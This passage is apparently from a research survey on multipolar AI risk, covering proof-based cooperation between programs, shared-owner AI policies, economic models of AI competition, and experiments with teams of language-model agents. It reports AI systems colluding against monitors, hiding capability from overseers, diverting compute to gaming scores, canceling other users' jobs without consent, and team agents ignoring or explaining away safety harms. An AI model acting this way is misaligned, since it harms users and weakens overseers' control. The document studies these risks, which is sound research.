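- **DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation")** looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

Against a program that always defects, CUPOD with a limit k of ten characters cooperates and loses a point, because no proof of defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

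CUPOD never exploits a cooperative opponent, since it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect. DUPOC looks less cooperative, but no opponent can exploit it. If k is large enough, two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect. Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of DUPOC would do, and about 95 percent wrongly guessed that they would defect. They usually reasoned that each copy would have to prove that the other had proved that the first had proved something, and so on forever. No proof of limited length could contain all that, they thought, so both searches would fail.

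### How a proof makes itself true

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that a particular statement is true if the system has a proof of it. Then the system can prove the statement itself. A consistent system of this kind can't meet that condition for every statement, even though a proof is supposed to guarantee truth.

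For two copies of DUPOC, let C be the statement that both cooperate. Leaving aside the lengths of the proofs, the argument goes like this:

1. If C has a proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes C true. This follows from the code, so the formal system can prove it.
2. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then C is true".
3. Suppose S has a proof. The system can combine S with the fact that S has a proof, and so prove C. By step 1, C is then true.
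4. Step 3 has shown that if S has a proof, then C is true. This is exactly what S means, so S now has a proof.
5. By step 3, C has a proof too. Both copies find it and cooperate.

There is no endless chain, because S refers to itself instead of containing one proof inside another. Critch had already proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that the proof fits within the length limit if k is large enough.

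For two copies of CUPOD, let the statement be that both defect. If the statement has a proof, each copy finds the proof and defects, which makes the statement true. The remaining steps are the same, so both copies find a proof of defection and defect. CUPOD cooperates by default, but the default never applies here because the search succeeds. A similar argument cannot show that CUPOD cooperates, because its code does not respond to proofs of cooperation.

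If k is very small, all the searches fail and the results are reversed: two copies of CUPOD cooperate and two copies of DUPOC defect. Making two copies of CUPOD better able to analyze each other can therefore cause them to defect.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to institutions that get along mainly because they don't understand each other. They advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to adopt DUPOC-like policies beforehand. Two such institutions could inspect each other and sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement would not need a penalty clause, because each institution would have a policy of cooperating once it was confident that the other would. However, unlike the programs in the theorem, which cannot change their code, a board can change its policy after signing.

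Two copies of CUPOD are a small example of agents that are harmless in one respect but still do badly together. A programmer can fix this by replacing each CUPOD with a DUPOC, which gives some support to Vanessa Kosoy's suggestion that people could ask AIs to design cooperative AI systems.

### Later proofs and a correction

The 2022 paper left ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered this question with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. Critch and his co-authors had considered this argument but saw a gap in it, because the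 rules for checking proofs might not treat the two words alike. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system that treats them alike.

The table gives the results when k is large enough.

| Opponent | CUPOD's result | DUPOC's result |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Always defects | Both defect | Both defect |
| A copy of itself | Both defect | Both cooperate |
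| The other design | CUPOD cooperates and loses a point | DUPOC defects and gets 3 points |

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an example that the 2022 paper had labeled "easy". In the example, a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". This program defects against everyone if k is large enough, but according to the 2022 paper it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists.

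A computer has now checked these results. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of proof code in about two months. This shows that language models can do the kind of reasoning the theorems require, at least about very simple programs.

### How far real AI agents fit the theorems

The theorems assume that each program can read its opponent's actual code. Companies usually keep the inner workings of their models secret. Publishing them would not be enough to apply the theorems, because nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. A company could also show its rivals one program and run another.

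A second problem is time, because the programs in the 2022 paper search for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order. Even an alphabet of only ten characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 characters. Critch and his co-authors reply that the order doesn't matter, so a better search could try the right proof first. But the length of the proof that two cooperating programs need is on Levine's list of open problems.

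One version of the theorems lets the programs act with some randomness, though they still need a rigorous proof about the probabilities. Each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with at least probability q. Both then cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or at least 80 percent if q is 0.9.

Duclaux and his co-authors relaxed the assumption of full visibility by giving each of eight simple programs only partial information about which one it was facing. In one version, a program cooperated if it was at least 80 percent sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full visibility. Stable full cooperation was impossible when the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent, but became possible at 48 percent. When programs needed to be only 50 percent sure, removing 14 percent of the uncertainty was enough.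 These thresholds depend on the eight programs and the kind of information they received, so they are not estimates for language models.

Their main concern was that transparency might help AI systems collude against people, for instance when one system is supposed to check another's work. Levine gives a similar warning. The theorems cover only outcomes for the players, so the automated companies in the production web could use the same methods to cooperate in ways that harm humanity.

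In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested language models in games where players can see each other's code. They first asked models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 percent when all the labels in the code were scrambled.

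They then had a model write programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins. After each match, the model could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model came to prefer simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move, but only about 10 percent of its later strategies showed no influence from the opponent's previous program. These experiments show that language models can use visible code, but they do not test Löb's theorem, because no program had to prove anything and the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without proofs.

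In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) also mention the ability to base actions on each other's source code as one way AI agents may differ strategically from people.

### One machine with two owners

Critch's earlier theorem, from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), concerns what ARCHES later called multi/single delegation, in which several people share one AI system. Critch worried that if two countries could not agree on how a shared system should behave, they would race to build their own. He therefore asked what kind of policy they should agree on, and required it to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other.

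The economist John Harsanyi showed how to serve the interests of several people who have the same beliefs. Under his approach, a machine with several owners gives each owner's interests a fixed weight and maximizes the weighted total. Critch proved that this can fail when the owners have different beliefs.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

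A robot with fixed weights can't give both of them 27. With equal weights, giving the whole cake to one person scores 0.5 × 30 = 15 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot always splits it. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its color.

The solution is to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot then sees. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, a ratio of nine to one. Giving Alice the cake is now the best choice. Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy must follow this rule for some choice of starting weights, and must use each owner's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that owner. The policy works like a bet that both owners accept because each expects to win.

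Even a small disagreement between owners can, over time, greatly change how much weight the machine gives each of them. Suppose a machine runs a business for Alice and Bob and starts by weighting their interests equally. Alice thinks sales have a 60 percent chance of rising in any month, and Bob thinks the chance is 40 percent. Each rise multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each fall divides it by 1.5. If sales rise in 60 of the first 100 months and fall in 40, the ratio becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The machine would then help Bob at Alice's expense only if he gained over 3,300 times as much as she lost.

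In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple learning agent of this kind and studied its behavior in a simple environment. Later work has cited their paper, including *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). As its title indicates, that paper finds that when objectives differ in how they weigh the present against the future, the machine's rewards must depend on past events as well as the current situation. Alice and Bob's machine also has to remember the past, since its weights depend on everything it has seen.

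### The fairness problem

A Pareto optimal policy can be unfair. As Critch points out, a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, because helping Bob might leave Alice worse off. The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Each owner should do at least as well as he or she would without the deal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Under the theorem, the machine also favors the owner whose predictions are more accurate, regardless of who needs more help.

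The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In a real negotiation, Alice might have private information, or exaggerate how well she could do without Bob so that he offers her a larger starting weight. The theorem also treats the machine as separate from the world it acts on, which would be wrong if someone could copy or simulate it.

The deal also has to hold after one side has lost. Bob agreed to the business arrangement because he expected sales to fall, but after 100 months he has almost no influence and good reason to back out. If Alice and Bob were countries, the loser might try to seize the machine or build its own, which would restart the race the deal was meant to prevent. Critch and Russell recognize that such contracts work only if both sides remain willing to honor them. They leave to future work the cases where the owners keep some control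 over the machine.

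## Models of competition, selection and human bargaining power

The Berkeley theorems cover a few programs or owners but not the economy around them. Other researchers have modeled whole populations of people and AI systems, which allows a more exact test of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep their influence only while institutions need them. Competition eliminates the AI systems that share with people in some of these models, but makes selfish systems serve people well in others.

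### When trade alone protects people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humanity and AI over a fixed stock of resources. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if talks broke down, which can be less than it had before they met. A shopkeeper who pays a protection racket is better off than if the gang broke his windows, but worse off than before the gang arrived. Mohseni therefore asks when people would be better off than they were before AI.

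People get a share x of the resources and AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, s is 5, and people reach the same payoff with a share of 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

In Mohseni's model, AI's output is its capability multiplied by its share of resources, as long as people get enough to maintain the labor and infrastructure that AI uses. If they get less, AI's productivity drops to a fraction θ of its full level. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. At θ = 0, AI can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it does not need them. AI's payoff is a weighted average of its output and the human payoff, and the weight α on the human payoff is its alignment.

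An AI with α = 0 shares only to protect its own output. A deal with such an AI can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if θ is below 1 minus the larger of two shares: the share that sustains human input and the share that restores the human baseline. If s = 5 and sustaining human input takes a share of 0.05, the larger share is the 0.2 that restores the human baseline, so θ must be below 0.8.

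At θ = 0.7, the AI could produce 70 percent of its maximum alone, so it would gain from any deal that left it more than 70 percent of the resources. It could give people 25 percent, and their payoff would be 0.71. At θ = 0.9, it would never give them more than 10 percent, so their payoff would be at most 0.39.

This condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with people and without them. A very powerful AI that needed human labor could be a better partner than a weaker one that did not. Some economists expect people always to have work, because even an AI that is better at every task gains by leaving people the tasks where its lead is smallest. Mohseni accepts that this would keep θ below 1, but it might not be enough. If people need 20 percent of resources but their work adds only 5 percent to AI's output, they cannot trade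 that work for what they need.

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but does not ensure it. Suppose a breakdown in talks would leave people with half their baseline payoff, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. People would then accept an offer of about 8 percent of the resources, even if the AI depended on them completely. In a test of 16,384 combinations of values, the condition held in 62 percent of cases, but trade alone kept people above their baseline in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

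People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. At θ = 0.9, the ability to destroy 15 percent of its potential output would raise the maximum share of resources it would concede from 10 to 25 percent. But the AI would then be better off if people did not exist, and a fixed ability to do damage gives people less leverage as the AI's output grows.

These results treat all AI systems as one party, so people can lose out in this model even without competition, as the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* implies.

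### How much an AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, people can stay above their baseline in a relationship that benefits both sides only if the AI cares about them. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, α must exceed κ/(κ + r), where κ is the AI's capability and r is how much people at their baseline gain from slightly more resources. This threshold rises with κ because an AI that can do more with each acre or kilowatt has to care more about people to leave it to them. At s = 5, r is about 1.84, so the threshold is 0.84 when κ is 10, 0.98 when κ is 100 and 0.998 when κ is 1,000.

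The numbers mean little because they depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. The trend toward perfect alignment depends on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which is that extra resources become ever more valuable to AI relative to their value to people. If human productivity grew as fast as AI's capability, with s always equal to κ, the required α would stay at 0.73. In the 16,384 cases, about 42 percent needed an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did otherwise.

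If AI systems remain tools, the public bargains with their owners, and α measures how much the owners care about everyone else. A system that serves a selfish owner perfectly would therefore have an α of zero. In this model, solving single/single alignment, as Christiano hopes to do, would protect the public only if the owners cared about the public or still needed it.

Competition between people can also destroy their leverage. If AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, the groups underbid one another until each gets only what it would have if talks failed, however badly AI needs the input. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of people control what AI depends on, such as computing. They stay above their baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92, while everyone else needs alignment of α = 0.81 at θ = 0.5. But Mohseni gave everyone else less bargaining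 power and more to lose. With the small group's parameter values, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

### Which systems spread

In Mohseni's model, AI variants compete by growing in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share of resources, and a misaligned one keeps everything unless monitors catch it. Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants give away. If that share is 20 percent and a misaligned variant loses half its resources when caught, monitors must catch it at least 40 percent of the time to stop it from spreading. The penalty can come from regulators, from customers who leave a bad product, or from developers who retire it.

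If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, fewer of them do their job as misalignment spreads. Suppose they catch half of the misaligned variants at first. These variants then die out if they start below a fifth of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. Detection may also get harder as AI improves. If people would stop any system they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable system has a reason to hide its ability even if it is aligned.

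Ely and Szentes made an earlier argument of this kind in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In their model, machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. As Hadfield and Koh describe it, some mutant machines copy themselves too readily, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from good ones, so prices fail to direct resources to the good machines. In every stable outcome, the whole economy consists of AI making more AI, and people consume nothing.

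### Farms that share their beer

People remain in charge in that model. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes human control and asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned. His agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. Each period, every barley farm meets a hops farm, and each agent can see the other's principles before deciding whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer. Each agent then gives part of its beer to people and invests the rest in winning new farms, which inherit its principles.

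An agent that puts weight a on giving chooses the share g that maximizes log(1 − g) + a log g. That share is a/(1 + a), so the agent gives nothing if a is 0, half if a is 1 and three quarters if a is 3.

Simple altruists lose because they expand more slowly. If each generation replaced the last and 1 percent of farms were selfish at the start, the selfish farms would become a majority in seven generations if the altruists gave away half their beer, and in about 90 if they gave away only 5 percent. Small gifts therefore delay the takeover, much as in Christiano's savings calculation, but do not prevent it.

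Altruistic farms can protect themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones, but somebody has to enforce this rule too. A farm that gives to people and trades with anyone loses nothing, because nobody checks whether it is selective. Once enough farms stop being selective, selfish ones can return. Adding a second rule, to trade only with farms that follow the first, leaves the same weakness, because nobody enforces whichever rule comes last.

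Chassang solves this with a recursive rule, under which a farm refuses any partner without the same rule. A few farms with different principles can then trade only with one another and die out. Enforcers that give away half their beer recover as long as selfish farms make up less than a third of the population.

The rule fails if mutations keep occurring. Selfish farms need to exceed one third of the population to win, but enforcers starting from a minority would need two thirds, since they give beer away and refuse most partners. Over a very long time with rare mutations, a population of ten farms would consist entirely of enforcers only about 0.2 percent of the time, and a larger population even less often.

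This result concerns the very long run. With 100 farms, a single selfish mutant has about a 4 in 10¹⁸ chance of taking over under Chassang's formula. If changes are rare and independent, the enforcers could outlast any period that matters to people. The danger is more immediate if many agents change at once, for example when a developer updates the model they all run on.

Chassang's pragmatic enforcers adjust to their numbers. If they eventually give away half their beer, they can follow this schedule:

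- Below half of the population, they trade with everyone and give nothing.
- Between a half and two thirds, they trade only with one another and still give nothing.
- Above two thirds, they start giving to people, and the amount rises with their numbers.

Pragmatic enforcers are never at a disadvantage to selfish farms. If mutations are rare and these are the only two types, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. But people receive nothing whenever the enforcers are weak. A pragmatic enforcer in the minority also behaves exactly like a selfish farm, so others can tell the two apart only by reading their principles. The same reliance on visible code limits the Berkeley theorems.

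### The simulation with language models

Chassang also had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model run the farms. Each simulation had 100 farms and 100 rounds, and he ran ten simulations for each set of starting principles. Every round, 40 farms died and successful farms won the replacements. Each farm also had a 25 percent chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles using only the latest round's events. Every agent then revised its whole list of principles, which could hold at most ten. The list was also the only place an agent could note which seeds grew best.

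| Starting principles | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| The same, and refuse partners who do not commit to giving 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| The same, and refuse partners without a rule like this one | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

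The recursive rule raised people's share but hardly changed the amount they received, because refused trades meant less beer. Pragmatic enforcement gave people about 25 percent more than the strict version. These farms departed from the theory by giving 30 percent even when their partner made no commitment to people, and by relaxing their trading rules when average giving fell below 40 percent.

Giving declined in every version. In the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6 percent for the three groups without pragmatic rules. Giving on the pragmatic farms stayed higher than in both other groups of enforcers throughout. The order was the same in ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In a single run with gpt-5-mini under a different method of rewriting, the recursive rule did worse than the simpler one, but pragmatic enforcement still did best.

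The agents seldom became purely selfish. Their promises to people grew weaker, became conditional or were replaced by notes about seeds. Some of the decline may therefore come from repeated editing of a short list, which would happen even without competition. Chassang did not report a version in which new farms went to existing ones at random, which would separate the effect of editing from that of competition. He also set the rates of death and rewriting high to save money, so the simulation does not show how fast real agents would drift.

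### Rivals that need human customers

In Chassang's game, giving beer to people never helps a farm. Competition works differently when AI systems want something that people have. Mohseni considers several AIs that each want humanity as a partner, when only one can have it. They raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from winning, which leaves people with a share of 1 − θ. At θ = 0.7 people would get 30 percent, more than the 20 percent they need at s = 5. At θ = 0.9 they would get 10 percent, however many bidders there were. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party, so there could be fewer bidders than systems.

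Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They study a person who consults several AI advisers with different biases and then makes the decision herself. Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to her own, even if no single adviser's goals do.

Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from rival drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, each with one drug, and each adviser scores a drug by its benefit to the patient, out of 100, plus 6 points if its own company makes it. The average score for either drug is then the patient's benefit plus 3, so the biases cancel and the average ranks the two drugs correctly.

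Each adviser fixes its way of answering in advance, knowing that the doctor will make the best use of the answers. Suppose that no adviser can gain by changing. Any one of them could switch to answering as a perfectly aligned adviser would, and the doctor would then make the same best choice whichever adviser had switched. Since none would gain by switching, each must like the current result at least as much as the result of that choice. The current result therefore scores at least as well on the average of their goals, which is close to the doctor's goal. Collina and colleagues prove that if the average is always within ε of her goal, apart from a constant, she loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser.

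The theorem assumes that one honest adviser could teach the doctor the best choice. The guarantee holds without this assumption in another version, where she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one. In both versions the advisers choose their strategies only once, so neither covers the tacit collusion that can develop when rivals keep reacting to one another.

Competition cannot remove a bias that every adviser shares. If the doctor could also prescribe exercise, from which neither company profits, the average would favor drugs by 3 points, and the theorem would guarantee only that she comes within 3 points of the best result. In the production web, all the companies gain from more production, so no average of their goals would give enough weight to the farmland and oxygen that only people need.

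Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by using 100 rewordings of one prompt to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average matched the original much better than any single version did. It could not have done worse than the best single version, because it can give that version all the weight, so only the size of the gain is informative. Rewordings of one prompt also tend to err in different directions around the same target. In a harder test using survey data, averages of several language models' answers also came closer to people's opinions than any one model did, across a wide range of questions.

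### Prices as a restraint

Ordinary prices can also restrain misaligned systems. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which people own all the firms, but each firm's AI agent decides how to use its computing power. The agent values the firm's profit, but also a score that the owner does not care about, such as one for passing tests without solving the underlying problem. Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, calls the computing power used on this score "diversion".

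If all the agents divert more computing, employees have less useful computing to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, which draws the agents back to useful work. This only partly offsets the diversion, so output, wages and profits all end up lower than they would be if the agents diverted less.

This discipline is limited because diversion also makes a disaster affecting every firm more likely, and such a disaster would destroy profits but not the agents' scores. The more the agents expect a disaster, the less they gain from useful work and the more they divert, so pessimism can be self-fulfilling. In one of Pinter's examples, the economy can settle with the agents diverting either 3 percent or 87 percent of their computing. A third equilibrium, at 35 percent, is unstable because small errors in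 the agents' expectations would push the economy away from it. The disaster in this example destroys 99 percent of output and has about a 14 percent chance of happening even at the lowest level of diversion.

Pinter asked leading language models for realistic values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with little diversion. This result rests on the language models' estimates and does not measure how real agents behave. Better checking by firms helps less than expected because it raises demand for labor and therefore wages, making useful computing less profitable. A small coordinated shift of spending from new AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off.

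### When people do better not to buy from AI

Two other models suggest that people could protect themselves by trading with one another. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which a fixed amount of money circulates and each agent permanently sets how it divides its spending between itself and others. An agent's purchases therefore affect how much money it will have later.

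Suppose a village gets 10 units of benefit per dollar from its own products and 18 from an AI company's. If the village and the company spend all their money on each other's products, each holds half the money on average, so the village gets 9 units for every dollar in circulation. If the village buys only its own products while the company keeps buying from it, the village ends up with all the money and gets 10. Buying from the company is worthwhile only if its products provide at least 20 units per dollar, twice as much as the village's own. Since the company would not keep buying from a village that bought nothing in return, trade between them stops.

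Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two people, where everyone gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs have no reason to buy from people, so money that people spend on the AIs never comes back. In every equilibrium, the two groups trade only among themselves, and people neither gain nor lose from the AIs' existence.

Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, let agents change their spending as their wealth changes. In their example, a woman with one unit of money can buy a service worth 100 from an AI, but the money never returns to her. She can instead buy a service worth 5 from her neighbor, who will then use the money to buy from her, so she can buy again every two periods. The endless series of purchases from her neighbor is worth more to her only if she values each period at more than about 97.5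 percent of the one before, so even a fairly patient person might choose the AI.

Both models leave out ways for the money to return, such as taxes on AI companies, dividends to human shareholders or new money from a central bank. They also fix the benefit per dollar, whereas in an ordinary market human goods would become cheaper if nobody bought them, until some AI found them worth buying. Even if people kept a separate economy, they would have no influence over the automated one.

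### Why the conclusions differ

The models' conclusions differ partly because competition rewards different things in them. The AI advisers gain by being useful to the person whose decision they need to influence. Chassang's farms need only beer and other farms. If new farms required land that people owned, farms could obtain it by giving the owners beer, and generous farms might grow faster than selfish ones. Mohseni's θ therefore matters even in models that do not include it. Pinter's price discipline also depends on AI needing human workers. If AI could do their jobs, a fall in wages would do little to make its useful work more profitable.

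A second difference is whether the systems' goals can change. Collina and colleagues assume fixed goals whose errors partly cancel, and Pinter assumes a fixed preference for scores. Neither model allows the worst systems to multiply. If each company in the doctor example kept copying whichever adviser sold the most drugs, all the advisers would gradually come to favor drugs over exercise, and the average of their goals, which had protected the doctor, would no longer match hers.

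Some models assume that people can stop buying from AI without losing anything else. These models leave out land and energy, so people and AI never compete for the same resource. Mohseni agrees that an AI that took nothing from people would leave them as well off as before. But if automated companies could outbid people for farmland, a village that refused to trade with them could still lose its fields.

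In Critch's production web, competition improves companies' products while the companies still need human customers and workers. Once they no longer do, companies that spend less on people grow faster. Good service in the early years would therefore be poor evidence that it would continue. A better warning sign would be how much AI systems still depend on people for labor, chips and power, which Mohseni recommends monitoring alongside the systems' capability.

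## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can also study interacting AI systems directly by putting language models to work in small teams, offices and markets. These experiments test three claims from the literature on multipolar failure: that a group of safe systems can be unsafe, that competition selects for worse behavior, and that the outcome hardly depends on which system plays which role.

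### Teams that missed what one agent caught

Suppose a hospital wants a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The hospital wants to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14.

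Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave this job to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent on a team ran the same Claude model. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught. In a second task, the agents built a program that recommends 50 news articles from a set of 90. Half of the 90 are misinformation, which tends to get the most views, so a more accurate list is less popular. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points lower the average team scored than a single agent.

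| Claude model | Shortfall in sepsis cases caught | Shortfall in accurate articles recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

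The experiment followed up *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents also wrote consulting proposals. The earlier study based its ten tasks on real American enforcement cases, such as one against a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. On a scale from 0 to 1 for ethics, human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' work an average of 0.38 and the single agents' work 0.72. When one member of a team raised an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. But the teams' proposals scored higher on business goals, which gives companies a reason to use teams.

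These results support the claim that individually safe agents can form a less safe team, but they do not show that this always happens. In the study by Shen and colleagues, replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 almost closed the gap in consulting and on the sepsis task, but left it unchanged on the news task. GPT models showed no consistent gap. The large sepsis gaps for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the later experiment suggest that the improvement did not last, although the two studies used different team structures.

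### When safety is nobody's job

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read every agent's transcript in the sepsis task and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that it missed patients with sepsis, and tried to fix it. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation. Teams were less likely than single agents to do these things. Most programmers tested only their own part, and some who saw the harm ignored it, explained it away or said fixing it was another agent's job.

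Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting for the three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviors account for 84 percent of the gap. On the news task they account for 16 percent, which could be due to chance. Even the 84 percent is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which teams tested their programs.

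The tests of remedies are better evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned the remedies to teams at random. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help on either task. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help either. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points. Having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements raised it by 15. The two together raised it by 32, which put the teams slightly ahead of single agents. On the news task, the combination closed about 8 points of the 12-point gap between teams and single agents, while a safety lead alone made almost no difference.

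This experiment shows diffusion of responsibility, TASRA's first category, among cooperative agents that each have a sensible job. But one owner controlled all nine agents and could appoint a safety lead, which nobody could do in the production web.

### One agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to multi/multi delegation by giving each user a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in which users share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a product before a deadline. Using up to five recent models, they compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served every user. They measured results that users would care about, whereas earlier experiments on shared resources, such as GovSim (2024), scored agents by their payoffs in a game.

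In the computing scenarios, between four and 16 researchers want more computing than the budget allows, and each tells an agent how urgent the work is. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, while teams of agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they could not. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models interfered more, canceling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, but the users whose jobs were canceled were worse off.

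Much of the loss in the other scenarios came from poor procedure rather than conflicting interests. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always received a message about the request, but had read that message in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46 percent when the runs were repeated without the block.

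At the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5's agents succeeded 70 percent of the time when they could message one another and 81 percent when they could only share notes on patients. Stricter instructions about booking and following up on information raised the messaging team's success rate to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent.

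These results are relevant to Vanessa Kosoy's suggestion that loyal AI systems could work out how to cooperate. In the computing scenarios, Opus 5 teams achieved 47 percent as much as their coordinator, and Sonnet 5 teams 38 percent. The stronger model cooperated somewhat better relative to what it could do alone, but still lost more than half the value. In the code queue, however, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one, provided they all knew which changes the release manager considered most important. Rival companies would first have to agree on such priorities.

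Copies of one model can also fail because they make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between options to complete eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, the average fell to 5.1, but when each saw a different number, it rose to 7.3. Different numbers also helped groups running on Gemini, but not groups running on Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice whatever they saw.

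### Does competition reward bad behavior?

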